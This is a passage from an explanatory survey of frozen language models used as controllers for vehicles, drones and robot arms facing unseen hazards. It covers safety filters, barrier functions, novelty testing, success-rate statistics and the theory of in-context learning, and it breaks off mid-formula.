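# Language models as controllers facing unseen hazards without further training

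## What is a language-model controller, and what stays fixed?

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Recent ones also accept images. A language-model controller is a system in which such a model repeatedly chooses actions or manoeuvres for a machine while the machine runs. The machine may be a car, a drone, a robot arm or a spacecraft, and in much of the research it is simulated. At each turn, software gives the model a description of the situation, the model returns a short answer such as "slow down", and other software turns that answer into motion.

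Control engineers first used language models as assistants, for instance to write control code or tune parameters. A survey of the field, *When control meets large language models* (2026), dates their move into the action loop to the past two years. They appeal to engineers partly because they need no training on the task. A model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, stay as the developers left them, so engineers call the model frozen. They hope the general knowledge it learned from text will help the machine handle situations nobody prepared it for.

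### One decision cycle

*Pedestrian-Aware LLM-Driven Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Baimbetova, Yonekura and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a car on a simulated three-lane road with pedestrians crossing it. At the start of each cycle, the traffic simulator supplies exact numbers for the car's position, speed, heading and lane, and for the movements of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. A real car would have to extract these from cameras and other sensors, with errors that the simulation leaves out. A program then writes the numbers out as text and adds the traffic rules and the current goal, such as yielding to pedestrians. The language model reads this text, called the prompt.

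The model answers in ordinary words, for example that the car should slow down because a pedestrian is ahead. A parser, which is a fixed piece of code, maps the answer to one of five manoeuvres: stay idle, turn left, turn right, accelerate or decelerate. The language model's part ends there. A motion planner, the low-level controller in this system, takes a target speed and heading from the decision and computes

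acceleration = (target speed − current speed) / time interval,

cut off at the most the car can physically manage in either direction. Suppose the car travels at 10 m/s, the target is 4 m/s, the interval is one second and the car can brake at 4 m/s² (figures chosen for illustration). Reaching the target would take 6 m/s² of braking. The planner applies 4, and the car is still doing 6 m/s when the next cycle begins. Meanwhile the pedestrian has moved too, perhaps back the way they came, and the new state goes into the next prompt. Researchers call a test like this closed loop, because each action changes what the controller sees next.

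Many systems also have a safety filter, a component without a language model that checks or corrects an action before the machine carries it out. The system built by Baimbetova and colleagues has none. Its planner keeps the acceleration within physical limits, but nothing downstream of the language model blocks a manoeuvre that would hit someone. The filter's position varies between systems. *SAGE-LLM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a drone controller, checks the model's verbal plan before any lower controller acts on it. *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (Acharya, Goyette and colleagues, 2026) puts the filter at the end, where it corrects the numerical command.

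### How much the model decides

At one extreme, the model outputs motor commands. In *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program* (Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares, 2025), GPT-3.5 and LLaMA received the positions and velocities of two spacecraft as text and replied with thrust directions along three axes, such as forward, left and up. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the equivalent for robot arms "direct robot control", where the model writes numerical targets, such as a position and orientation for the gripper.

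Even at this level, the model usually relies on some ordinary code. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), a test of several leading models on robot-arm tasks, an adapter breaks each "move to" instruction into a series of smaller commands. In *Embo-Harness*, Wu, Liao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra for a robot arm's joint angles. The model produced them directly in only about 30% of cases, and often wrote a program to do the geometry instead.

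A model can also pick from a list of named manoeuvres, as in the driving system above, and leave the steering and braking to a planner, or it can assign goals. Acharya and colleagues simulate a team of four robots defending a region against intruders. Every three or five simulated seconds, a language model gives each defender a role: hold the perimeter, scout, work with a teammate to capture an intruder, or collide with an intruder. The model also names the target for the last two roles, but it doesn't set any defender's speed or heading.

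Language-model controllers for machines that must avoid moving hazards mostly choose manoeuvres or goals. According to the survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026), this is because a language model cannot always respond fast enough for continuous control, and because safety limits on force or distance must hold whatever the model writes. Runs in *Embo-Harness* mostly took around 10 to 15 minutes each. A drone approaching a pylon can't wait between movements the way a robot arm at a table can.

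### Instructions, examples and retrieval

A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions and the current scene, while a few-shot prompt also includes worked examples. Carrasco and colleagues wrote a single example for GPT-3.5, containing past observations, a few lines of reasoning, and the thrust command that followed. With this example and a request to reason step by step, the average closest approach to the target in one scenario fell from 328 m to 22 m, and the failure rate across scenarios fell from 37.5% to zero.

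Not all of that can be credited to the model's ability to generalise. Most of the failures were badly formed commands, which an example of a well-formed command can fix. The reasoning in the example also stated a piloting rule (thrust against any sideways drift, and towards the target), so some of the skill came from the people who wrote it. Examples can be much simpler than this. In *VIA* (2026), where unmodified coding agents operate robots, a written list of waypoints raised success on simulated tasks from 62% to 76% with one agent and from 68% to 74% with another.

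Retrieval automates the choice of what to add to the prompt. The system searches a memory bank of past cases and adds those most like the present one. Baimbetova and colleagues reduce each past moment to five numbers: the distance ahead to the pedestrian, the sideways offset, the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the time to collision. The program finds the stored moments whose numbers are closest to the current ones and turns them back into text, with the reasoning and the action chosen at the time. One of their memory banks holds 82 moments and another holds 114. Human judgement also affects which moments count as closest, because the researchers weighted the five numbers by hand and gave sideways offset more weight when a collision is near.

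A system can also retrieve information other than past cases. Zhao and colleagues store knowledge about drone flight as a graph, a network of linked entries that leads from the type of scene to a strategy and then to control settings. Both kinds of retrieval make the prompt longer. In *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (2026), a study of driving agents, the prompt for each decision had 210 tokens (word fragments) without memory and between 274 and 1,038 with it, so comparing decisions with and without memory also means comparing prompts of different lengths.

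### What "without further training" leaves open

"Without further training" means only that the language model's weights are not adjusted for the task or during it. *Show-Harness* (2026) runs the same robot interface in two modes. In one, a large frozen model controls the robot zero-shot. In the other, the researchers fine-tune a small model on demonstrations, adjusting its weights to make the demonstrated actions more probable. Only the frozen mode counts as working without further training. Vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into low-level robot actions, don't count because they learn from robot data. According to *MotorMind* (2026), moving one to a new setting commonly takes fresh demonstrations and more fine-tuning.

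Almost everything else is allowed, including writing rules into the prompt, filling a memory bank, or training another component of the system. Zhao and colleagues describe SAGE-LLM as "train-free", and its language model is frozen, but a trained reinforcement-learning controller flies the drone when the planner classifies the situation as safe. The researchers also built the knowledge base around a particular scene with five spherical obstacles. Acharya and colleagues are stricter and use no fine-tuning, task-specific training data or reinforcement learning. Even so, they explain the trade-off between capturing an intruder and ramming it in the prompt, and people designed the controllers that carry out each role. If the model keeps returning malformed output, the defenders revert to a default role. Qwen3-30B, one of the six models tested, triggered this default so often that the researchers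 left it out of their main comparison.

This surrounding work can matter a lot, according to the results in *Embo-Harness*. GPT-6 Astra initially succeeded in 43% of runs on 20 robot-arm tasks. Wu and colleagues then changed the format and length of its commands, gave it more reasoning time and sharper images, and let it send short sequences of actions at once. Success rose to 90% without any change to the model's weights. They chose each setting by its score on those same 20 tasks, so the 90% probably overstates the system's performance; the finished system scored 83% on the full set of 120. These success rates measure the whole system, and attributing them to the language model requires a further experiment in which the other parts are changed or removed.

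### Reinforcement learning and model predictive control

These tests usually compare the language model with a reinforcement-learning policy, a controller trained by trial and error. The policy acts in a simulator and receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and training adjusts its weights to favour actions that lead to higher rewards. Baimbetova and colleagues trained one for 200,000 time steps to choose driving manoeuvres. *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) points out that most of the computing happens before deployment. The finished policy then runs very fast.

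Model predictive control computes commands while the machine runs, using a mathematical model of how the machine moves. From the current state, the computer searches for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over a short period ahead, subject to limits on speed and acceleration. It carries out the beginning of that plan, measures the machine's new state, and plans again. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, presents optimal control, which includes this method and starts from a mathematical model, as complementary to reinforcement learning, which starts from experience.

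In the system of Acharya and colleagues, the planning horizon is 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The cost has two parts, a penalty for control effort and a term that depends on the robot's role. For a robot told to hold the perimeter, the role term is the squared distance to the boundary point nearest the closest intruder. For a robot told to capture, it is the squared distance to where the intruder will be if it keeps its current velocity. When the language model assigns a new role, the role term changes and the rest of the controller stays the same.

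### A control barrier function in one dimension

Many safety filters rest on a control barrier function, a function of the machine's state that is positive when the state is safe and that the filter uses to limit actions so that it stays safe. Take a robot moving straight towards an obstacle. Let x be the distance to the obstacle, d the margin the robot must keep, and u its speed of approach. The function h = x − d is positive as long as the robot is outside the margin. The filter allows h to shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

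dh/dt ≥ −a·h, where a is a constant that the designer picks.

The distance falls at speed u, so dh/dt = −u, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(x − d).

With a = 0.5 per second and d = 2 m, the speed limit is 4 m/s at a distance of 10 m, 1 m/s at 4 m, and zero at 2 m. If the controller requests 3 m/s, the filter allows it at 10 m but reduces it to 1 m/s at 4 m. If a robot starts at 10 m and always travels at the limit, its spare distance shrinks more and more slowly, from 8 m to about 2.9 m after two seconds and about 1.1 m after four, and in theory never reaches zero. As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains, the filter changes the requested command as little as the condition permits, regardless of what produced the request. It is therefore well suited to a language model, whose output comes with no guarantee.

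The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the filter's commands. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, work through a similar example with a wall and note that setting speed directly is unrealistic, since real machines command forces or accelerations. In the example above, a robot that follows the limit down from 4 m/s has to brake at 2 m/s². A robot with weaker brakes will violate the condition even with a perfect filter. Some filters also enforce the condition less strictly than the theory does. Acharya and colleagues let theirs violate it with a penalty, and they remove the distance requirement for a robot ordered to ram an intruder.

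For unseen hazards, the most important condition is that the filter gets an accurate value for x, the distance to the obstacle. If the sensors report 10 m when the true distance is 4 m, the filter permits 4 m/s where it should permit 1 m/s. If they miss the obstacle entirely, the filter has no value for x and doesn't limit the speed.

### Why use a language model at all

A fast, well-trained policy with a good filter is often hard to beat in familiar conditions, but it can fail in new ones. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a racing-drone policy trained on a single track turned right on a new one and crashed, because its training track had started with a right turn. Another drone policy, in *Flying on Imagination* (2026), reached its target in 99.5% of flights through the layout it had trained on, but it had overfitted to those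 particular obstacles.

Varied training helps a policy handle new conditions, but it has limits. In *Flying on Imagination*, a policy trained on many obstacle placements succeeded in 72% of flights through a new layout. The policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) handled randomly placed obstacles but failed on unfamiliar track layouts. A fair test therefore compares a language-model controller with a policy that had varied training, because beating a policy trained on a single scene proves little.

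A language model has never steered anything, but its training text describes falling ladders, icy roads and children chasing balls. Robot-arm results give some support to the idea that this text can help it control a machine. Du and colleagues analysed GPT-6 Astra's actions across 12 sets of manipulation tasks and found that only 0.2% of the failed actions involved the wrong object, category or order, while grasping was the main weakness. The 0.2% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis compared each action with the intention the model had just stated, so it would miss a mistaken intention carried out correctly. It may matter more that about half of the successful runs contained at least one failed action, after which the model detected the problem and tried again. Retrying works for a dropped cup but is much less useful after a collision.

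## What counts as an unseen hazard, and how is it tested?

A hazard is unseen only relative to some set of earlier cases. For a language-model controller, there are at least three such sets: the scenes used to train the rival policy, the cases in the controller's memory bank, and the text used to train the language model. A falling ladder, for example, could be missing from the training scenes and the memory bank but common in the text.

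### New to which part of the system?

Baimbetova and colleagues use "unseen" in two of these senses. In their first experiment, a single pedestrian crossing the road counts as unseen because the rival policies had trained only on traffic between vehicles. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a test of generalisation, not an equal comparison. In their second experiment, the same hazard counts as "seen" because the memory bank holds such crossings, and that label also covers runs in which the models had no memory bank. The abstract describes pedestrians turning back halfway across as an unseen behaviour, but in the fourth experiment the researchers build the memory bank from such cases and list them as seen. For each success rate in the study, a reader has to check what the hazard was new to.

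Robotics researchers who know what their models were trained on can define "unseen" more exactly. *FlowEval* (2026) compares four robot models on demonstrations from settings that were either present in or absent from each model's pretraining, the large first stage of training. The same dataset can therefore be seen for one model and unseen for another. In a check on a dataset called RoboCasa, demonstrations that were left out of pretraining but came from settings used in it scored like the familiar ones, so a new case is not always a new kind of case. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a study of robot arms, states that the developers kept the test scenes, backgrounds, lighting and individual objects out of training. This claim is clear but limited, because an object the robot has never handled, such as a particular mug, may still belong to a familiar kind.

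Outsiders usually can't make such a claim about a language model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests its models take. Releasing model weights doesn't solve the problem, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models appear in several of the drone and pursuit studies, all do so but averaged only 30 points out of 100. European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so. Even a good summary would describe sources and could not establish whether a model had read about a particular manoeuvre.

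*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust on a benchmark that resembles its pretraining data, then fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. For a language-model controller, "unseen" can therefore nearly always mean only that a hazard is new to the rival or to the memory bank. Such tests can still show whether the model applies what it has read, but not how it would cope with a danger nobody has described.

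*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) turns the idea of a reference set into a formula. A state of the world w is new to an agent if even the most similar state in its experience E is further away than some threshold:

min D(w, e) > δ, taken over all states e in E,

where D measures how different two states are and δ is the threshold. Someone has to choose both D and δ, and the choice can decide the answer. The framework also separates novelty in the world from novelty in what the sensors report. A smeared camera lens makes a familiar street look strange although nothing in the street is new. The reverse also happens. In the driving system's five-number retrieval, a child on a scooter and a jogger at the same speed and place would be identical.

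### A scale of novelty

Unfamiliar cases also differ in what is unfamiliar about them. The table sets out five kinds of change.

| What changes | Example | Why the old response may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects, rearranged | Five spheres hang in new places in a drone's airspace | A memorised route runs into one |
| More of them | Eight spheres instead of five | Avoiding one sphere leads towards another |
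| A new kind of object | A cylinder too tall to fly over | One of the usual ways round is closed |
| A new behaviour | A pedestrian stops and starts while crossing | The predicted path is wrong |
| New rules | Tyres have less grip everywhere | The car's own braking has a different effect |

The scale simplifies an eight-level hierarchy that novelty researchers drew up for AI systems in open environments. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) reproduces their levels, which start with single objects, agents and actions, continue with relations and interactions between several of them, and reach rules, which constrain everything at once. Higher levels may call for different techniques, but they are not always harder, because each level contains novelties of varying difficulty, according to *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*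 (2023). For a drone, a rearrangement that closes the only gap can be worse than a strange object far off to one side.

Success on the first two rows is weak evidence for using a language model, because avoiding rearranged spheres is mostly geometry, which an ordinary planner already handles well. General knowledge from text helps more when a pedestrian hesitates or an unfamiliar object appears.

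A test also needs a stated starting point. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) starts with a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and defines generalisation as a list of named changes to that task. It groups the changes by which of the controller's inputs and outputs they affect. New lighting, for example, alters only the image. If a controller fails after one named change, researchers know which change to investigate, which they wouldn't if the scene differed in ten ways at once.

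### Held-out scenes and generated scenes

The simplest method is to keep some scenarios out of all preparation. Zhao and colleagues trained the rival policies in the same scene they used to build their drone's knowledge base, which had five spheres in a fixed layout. They then tested every system, without adjustment, in three held-out suites. One moved the spheres, another changed their number to three or eight, and the last mixed in cylinders. The suites are new to both the rivals and the knowledge base, so this design controls two of the three reference sets. Its weakness is that the people who designed the controller also chose the test scenarios.

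In procedural generation, a program draws each scene at random from a set of parameters, so the test's designers don't choose the scenes individually. Baimbetova and colleagues used 50 random seeds per scenario, each producing a different starting position and path for the pedestrian. A generator can produce as many cases as the available computing power allows, but only within its parameters. For example, if the parameters describe only walking pedestrians, the generator will never produce one who falls over.

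A test can also introduce a new element partway through. *NovelGym* (2024), a simulated environment for testing agents, measures performance under known conditions, then adds something new, such as an axe, and records both the immediate drop in performance and the recovery. For a frozen model, the immediate drop is more informative, because any recovery has to come from the prompt, the memory bank or another part of the system. In a closed-loop test near a hazard, the controller may also have no time to recover.

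### Unfamiliar opponents and decoys

An unseen hazard can also be an unfamiliar opponent. In cross-testing, researchers train several pursuers, each against a different kind of evader, and then run each pursuer against the evaders it did not train against. *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) used this method with a simulated four-legged robot that could run at 3 m/s, chasing an evader limited to 2.5 m/s. The pursuers were neural networks trained for the task, without a language model. One trained against an evader that picked a random new speed and turning rate every one to three seconds, another against an evader that had learned to escape by trial and error, and the last against an evader playing the mathematically optimal strategy.

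Training against stronger but less varied opponents led to overfitting. When the pursuer trained on the optimal evader faced the random one, the pattern of its capture times still resembled that against the optimal evader. Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the pursuers against an evader that none had trained on, which ran straight for two to four seconds, turned briefly, and ran straight again. They let each pursuer adjust part of its network to the new opponent. The pursuer trained on random motion tripled its capture frequency within five minutes. The one trained on the learned evader started well but needed more data to improve, and the one trained on the optimal evader failed to adapt. The researchers concluded that broad coverage in training helps more than specialisation.

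Variety may not be the whole explanation. The optimal strategy assumes that both sides always know each other's exact position. A robot guided by a camera doesn't know this, so the pursuer trained on that strategy could not really imitate it. The five-minute adjustment also changes the policy's weights, while a frozen language model's weights stay fixed. For choosing rivals, the study shows that a policy trained against only one opponent is easy to beat, a weakness already known in policies trained on only one scene.

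Cross-testing would also help evaluate language models. In Acharya and colleagues' multi-robot game, the same model plans for both the defenders and the intruders. If intruders rarely break through, the model may be defending well or attacking badly, and only games between different models can show which.

Decoys test for a different error, which is treating everything unfamiliar as a threat. In a second experiment by Acharya and colleagues, each contact that the defenders detect has a 70% chance of being a hostile drone, a 15% chance of being a bird and a 15% chance of being a harmless civilian drone. The model receives an unlabelled picture of each contact and must judge whether it is hostile. The birds were too easy, with at most one attack on a bird in 240 games, so nearly all the information came from the civilian drones, which resemble the hostile ones.

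### Searching for failures automatically

Random scenes mostly produce uneventful runs, since dangerous combinations are rare. An automated search moves towards failures by using the result of each run to choose the next scene. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models for this search in CARLA, a driving simulator. It divides the area around the car under test into eight regions for other vehicles and one for the car itself. A scenario is a list of target regions and speeds for each of the other vehicles. For example, a vehicle cuts in by moving to the front-left region at 32 mph and then directly ahead. The smaller model writes ten scenarios at a time, the simulator runs them, and the outcomes go into the next prompt. When the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving, a stronger model provides new guidance.

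On average, 91% of the scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for a genetic algorithm, which creates new scenarios from the most dangerous earlier ones. These figures measure how well each method finds scenarios that cause collisions, so they can't be used to estimate how often the car would crash in ordinary traffic.

Many of the crashes were also ones that no driver could have prevented. Ghazal and colleagues call a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 m of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than

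v²/(2a) + 1.5 m,

where v is its speed and a is an assumed braking limit of 6.5 m/s². At 20 m/s the car would need about 32 m. By this rule, about 60% of the collisions of CARLA's built-in autopilot were avoidable, with 40% in one set-up and 80% in another that used a different speed policy. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves and treat the result as weak evidence of a fault that engineers could correct. They tested the built-in autopilot and a neural-network driver called TransFuser, neither of which is a language-model controller, but nothing in the method depends on what drives the car.

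Other searches are designed to find realistic failures. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes adaptive stress testing, which looks for disturbances that cause a failure and are also likely to occur. It also covers importance sampling, which makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects for this mathematically, so that engineers can estimate the real risk from far fewer simulated miles. *SPHINX* (2026) points out that a search can find only what its hand-designed search space contains, a limit that applies to all these methods. For example, a search over a grid of surrounding vehicles will produce many kinds of squeeze and cut-in, but not a ladder falling off a lorry.

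### Noticing that a case is unfamiliar

All of these methods measure how well a controller handles unfamiliar cases. Out-of-distribution detection is the separate task of recognising such cases while the machine is running. A controller may handle an unfamiliar case well even if it isn't detected, and may still act dangerously after a correct warning.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews these detectors and distinguishes a system's operational design domain from what its model has learned. The domain is the set of conditions for which engineers claim the system is safe, and the model learns a smaller and imperfect region. The paper's example is a traffic-sign reader built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain, so the safety claim doesn't cover it. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but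 the model may have seen too few pictures to learn it. A third sign may have been in the training data but not learned, because of how the engineers set up the training. The last two cases are more worrying because the safety claim covers them.

The survey also distinguishes kinds of shift between training and use. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their correct interpretation doesn't, as when a vision system trained by day is used at night. In a semantic shift, the meanings change, for instance because a new class of object appears. In reinforcement learning, the corresponding distinction is between changes in what the agent observes and changes in how the world responds, such as a change in tyre friction.

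Some detectors are part of the model, and others are separate algorithms wrapped around it. Many measure how far a new input lies from the training data. If a language model's training data is secret, engineers have to use another reference set, perhaps the memory bank. An alarm then means only that the input is unlike the cases in the memory bank. Hodge and colleagues recommend setting a measurable target for any detector, such as a maximum rate of false alarms at a given rate of correct alarms. Engineers can use detectors before deployment to find gaps in their data, or at run time to trigger a fallback.

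### Three rates

Zhao and colleagues report three measures, which recur in this field under various names:

success rate = runs that reach the goal / all runs

safe-step rate = 1 − (time steps with a violation / all time steps)

safe-episode rate = runs without any violation / all runs

In the drone-pursuit study, a run succeeds if the pursuer locks on to the target drone, even if it hits something on the way. A standard reinforcement-learning policy without safety constraints, tested for comparison, succeeded in 92% of its runs but completed only 52% safely, so at least 40% of its runs reached the goal and also broke a safety rule. Baimbetova and colleagues count a run as successful only if the car finishes without a collision, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

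Safe-step rates look reassuring because the denominator is so large. With the spheres in random positions, Zhao and colleagues' drone had a safe-step rate of 99.68% and a safe-episode rate of 85%. Suppose each step carried an independent 0.32% chance of a violation and a run lasted 50 steps (a length chosen for illustration). The chance of a clean run would be

0.9968⁵⁰ ≈ 0.85,

or 85%. Over 100 steps it would fall to 73%, and over 500 steps to 20%. Without the length of a run, a safe-step rate says little about how often something goes wrong.

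Violations cluster in a few bad stretches because a drone that is too close to an obstacle at one step is usually still too close at the next. The unconstrained policy had a safe-step rate of 90.57%, and 52% of its runs had no violations. Independent violations would produce those figures only if runs lasted about seven steps. If its runs were all equally long, nearly a fifth of the steps in the runs with violations were unsafe. Another rival, which Zhao and colleagues trained with explicit safety constraints, raised the safe-step rate to 97.52%, yet only 48% of its runs had no violations. If a single collision destroys the machine, the safe-episode rate is the relevant measure.

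### How much could be chance

Most of these studies use few runs. The Wilson interval is a standard way of expressing the resulting uncertainty. For an observed share p in n runs, it extends from the lower to the upper value of

[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 17 of 20 runs are clean, p is 0.85 and the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The true rate could plausibly be two in three or nineteen in twenty. This is a realistic case: when Zhao and colleagues compare different language models in their system, every success rate and safe-episode rate is a multiple of 5%, which is what 20 runs per model would produce. The large number of time steps doesn't make up for the small number of runs, because steps within a run depend on each other.

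With 50 runs the interval is narrower but still wide. Baimbetova and colleagues report 94% success (interval 83.8% to 97.9%) with turn-back pedestrians, who were in the memory bank, and 82% (69.2% to 90.2%) with hesitating pedestrians, who were not. Fifty runs of each are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the 12-point drop, though it may reflect the novelty of the hazard. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

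The interval also accounts only for random variation within one scenario. Results from fifty hesitating pedestrians created by one generator help predict how the controller will handle another from that generator, but are much less useful for predicting how it will handle a cyclist.

### Simple rivals and a measure of progress

A controller can earn a perfect safety score by stopping and never moving again. In the first experiment by Baimbetova and colleagues, the reinforcement-learning controllers typically kept about 5 m to the side of the pedestrian, compared with 3.3 m for the language model. They look safer on distance alone, but they often braked so much that they never finished. Their low success rates therefore combine collisions and halts, which have very different consequences for the pedestrian. One of these controllers belongs to a family of policies that can detect unfamiliar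 situations and choose a cautious action, so some of its halts may have been the intended response to an unseen hazard.

A test therefore needs to measure progress as well as safety rates, using for example time to finish, distance covered or targets caught. The progress measure has to include failed runs. Baimbetova and colleagues record average speed only for successful episodes, so a car that stalls in half its runs could still have a high average speed.

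Comparing language models with simple scripted controllers helps show what their scores mean. If a script that always brakes does well, the test rewards excessive caution. The scenes were too easy if a script that ignores the hazard does well. A competent script can also show how much of the result depended on using a language model. Acharya and colleagues included a rule-based planner, whose intruders evade whenever a detected defender comes within a fixed distance and otherwise attack. It achieved the second-highest capture rate, behind Claude Haiku 4.5, and let intruders through less often than three of the five language models did.

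## What does theory say about learning from a prompt?

When a prompt contains worked examples, a frozen model often applies their pattern to a new case. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the effect disappears when the examples are removed. For a controller, the examples might be near-misses stored in a memory bank or the last few seconds of the machine's motion.

Theorists mostly study in-context learning in small models they train themselves, because the training data of commercial language models is largely secret. Since they choose every training task, they know which test tasks are new.

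### Regression as a laboratory

The standard task is linear regression, working out how an output depends on several inputs. The researcher picks a list of coefficients w and computes each output as

y = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

where x is a list of d input numbers. The coefficients define the task and are separate from the network's own weights. A prompt lists perhaps 50 pairs of x and y that share the same w, followed by one more x without its y. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has to predict the missing y.

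Each training prompt has a newly drawn w, so the network has to infer w from the pairs instead of memorising it. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error of its predictions. The researchers then freeze the weights and test the network.

A w is out-of-distribution if the training procedure could never, or almost never, draw it. If w₂ was zero in every training task, then w = (1, 1) is out-of-distribution, even though the inputs look the same. Suppose x held a car's brake pressure and the slope of the road, and y held the car's acceleration. An icy road would then be a new w, the kind of novelty that changes the rule relating x to y.

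### Fitting a familiar kind of function

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained three small GPT-2-style transformers, one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions and one on functions computed by small neural networks. They then gave each model examples of a kind of function it had not trained on. As the examples accumulated, the model's error approached that of an ordinary predictor fitted to the same examples but limited to the kind of function the model had trained on. The linear model, in effect, fitted the best straight line to a curve. Its error peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of input variables, a known feature of linear regression.

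Another model, trained on all three kinds, did about as well on new functions as whichever single-kind model did best. It behaved as if it picked the familiar kind with the lowest error on the examples. Wang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised predictor whose training tasks form clusters with bell-shaped (Gaussian) spreads. For two clusters A and B, the examples change their relative influence on the answer as follows:

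influence of A / influence of B = (prior share of A / prior share of B) × exp(Ψ_x + Ψ_w).

Ψ_x is larger when the inputs in the prompt resemble A's usual inputs more than B's. Under some conditions on the examples, Ψ_w is at least zero whenever A's function fits them better than B's does. The two terms can have opposite signs, so a situation that looks like one familiar type but behaves like another may get the wrong response.

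The researchers also tested a real language model, Llama-3-8B, on sorting words into ten categories by a random mathematical rule. Its accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, although it did much better when it could copy the answer from an earlier identical example. A GPT-2 model trained on the task mastered the rule, so the rule was learnable. Llama-3-8B is small and dates from 2024, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

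### New combinations of old tasks

All this suggests that a frozen model can't learn a new kind of function from its prompt, though it may still handle a new combination of familiar ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved when this works for a one-layer transformer with linear attention, a simplified design that can be analysed exactly. With long prompts, the best such model estimates w from the examples and keeps only the part that lies along directions w took in training.

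Two models learn to predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The first trains only on tasks in which w₂ is zero, so only x₁ matters. The second trains on a mixture in which only x₁ matters in half the tasks and only x₂ matters in the other half. Both training distributions give zero probability to tasks in which both inputs matter. The test task is w = (1, 1) with the query x = (2, 3), for which the right answer is 2 + 3 = 5. The first model drops w₂ and predicts 2, while the second keeps both coefficients and predicts 5.

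For training on a single subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent), Kwon and colleagues derive the average squared error with unlimited examples:

error = r sin²θ + σ²,

where r is the number of dimensions in the subspace, θ is the angle between the training and test subspaces, and σ² is the noise in the outputs. In the example r is 1, θ is 45° and there is no noise, so the error is 0.5 for tasks of average size one. Always answering zero would give an error of 1. With mixed training, the error can come as close to the noise level as desired at every angle, provided the prompts are long enough. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in this example, the theorem asks for more than 27 examples per prompt. A drone closing on an obstacle may not have time to collect them.

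The single-subspace model fails because its training tasks cover too few directions. A single Gaussian can be enough if it covers them all. When one Gaussian spread over all five dimensions, the error on differently distributed tasks fell towards zero. GPT-2 models showed the same patterns, including with curves. A model trained on one cosine wave failed on blends of three, while a model trained on the three separately predicted the blends almost perfectly.

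### How broad the training must be

This success depends on the model not learning its training tasks too exactly. A learner that had learned the mixed training tasks perfectly would always expect one coefficient to be zero, and would get (1, 1) wrong. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied this tension experimentally in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* They gave every w a length of one, so each task was a point on a sphere. Training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and test tasks came from narrow bands all the way to the opposite pole.

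When the cap reached less than about 120° from the pole, the models did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Beyond about 120°, the error was low everywhere, including on tasks nearly opposite the centre of the cap. This threshold rose to about 135° when the outputs were noisy, but it did not change with the number of inputs or layers. Across 480 models trained on between 4 and 2,048 different tasks, those trained on too few memorised them.

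The Bayes-optimal estimator for tasks from the cap always gives an answer inside the cap, so it fails near the opposite pole. The transformers did better there because they had not fitted the training distribution as closely. With short prompts, the narrowly trained models also beat ordinary least squares, the textbook regression method, on tasks from their own cap. Strong expectations therefore help a controller that has only a few examples of a familiar hazard, but they can mislead it about a new one.

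A 120° cap covers about 75% of the sphere with three inputs and 94% with the ten used in the main experiments. Even a narrow cap contains directions that together span the whole space, which would be enough for Kwon and colleagues' simplified model with very long prompts. Goddard and colleagues' full transformers still failed with narrow caps, so they needed broad training as well as directions that span the space.

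### When familiar parts fail to combine

A new hazard may need several familiar actions in sequence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, analyse tasks that never occurred in training but can be split into K familiar steps. With N examples of each step, they bound the total error by

the sum over all steps of β e^(−αN) + ε.

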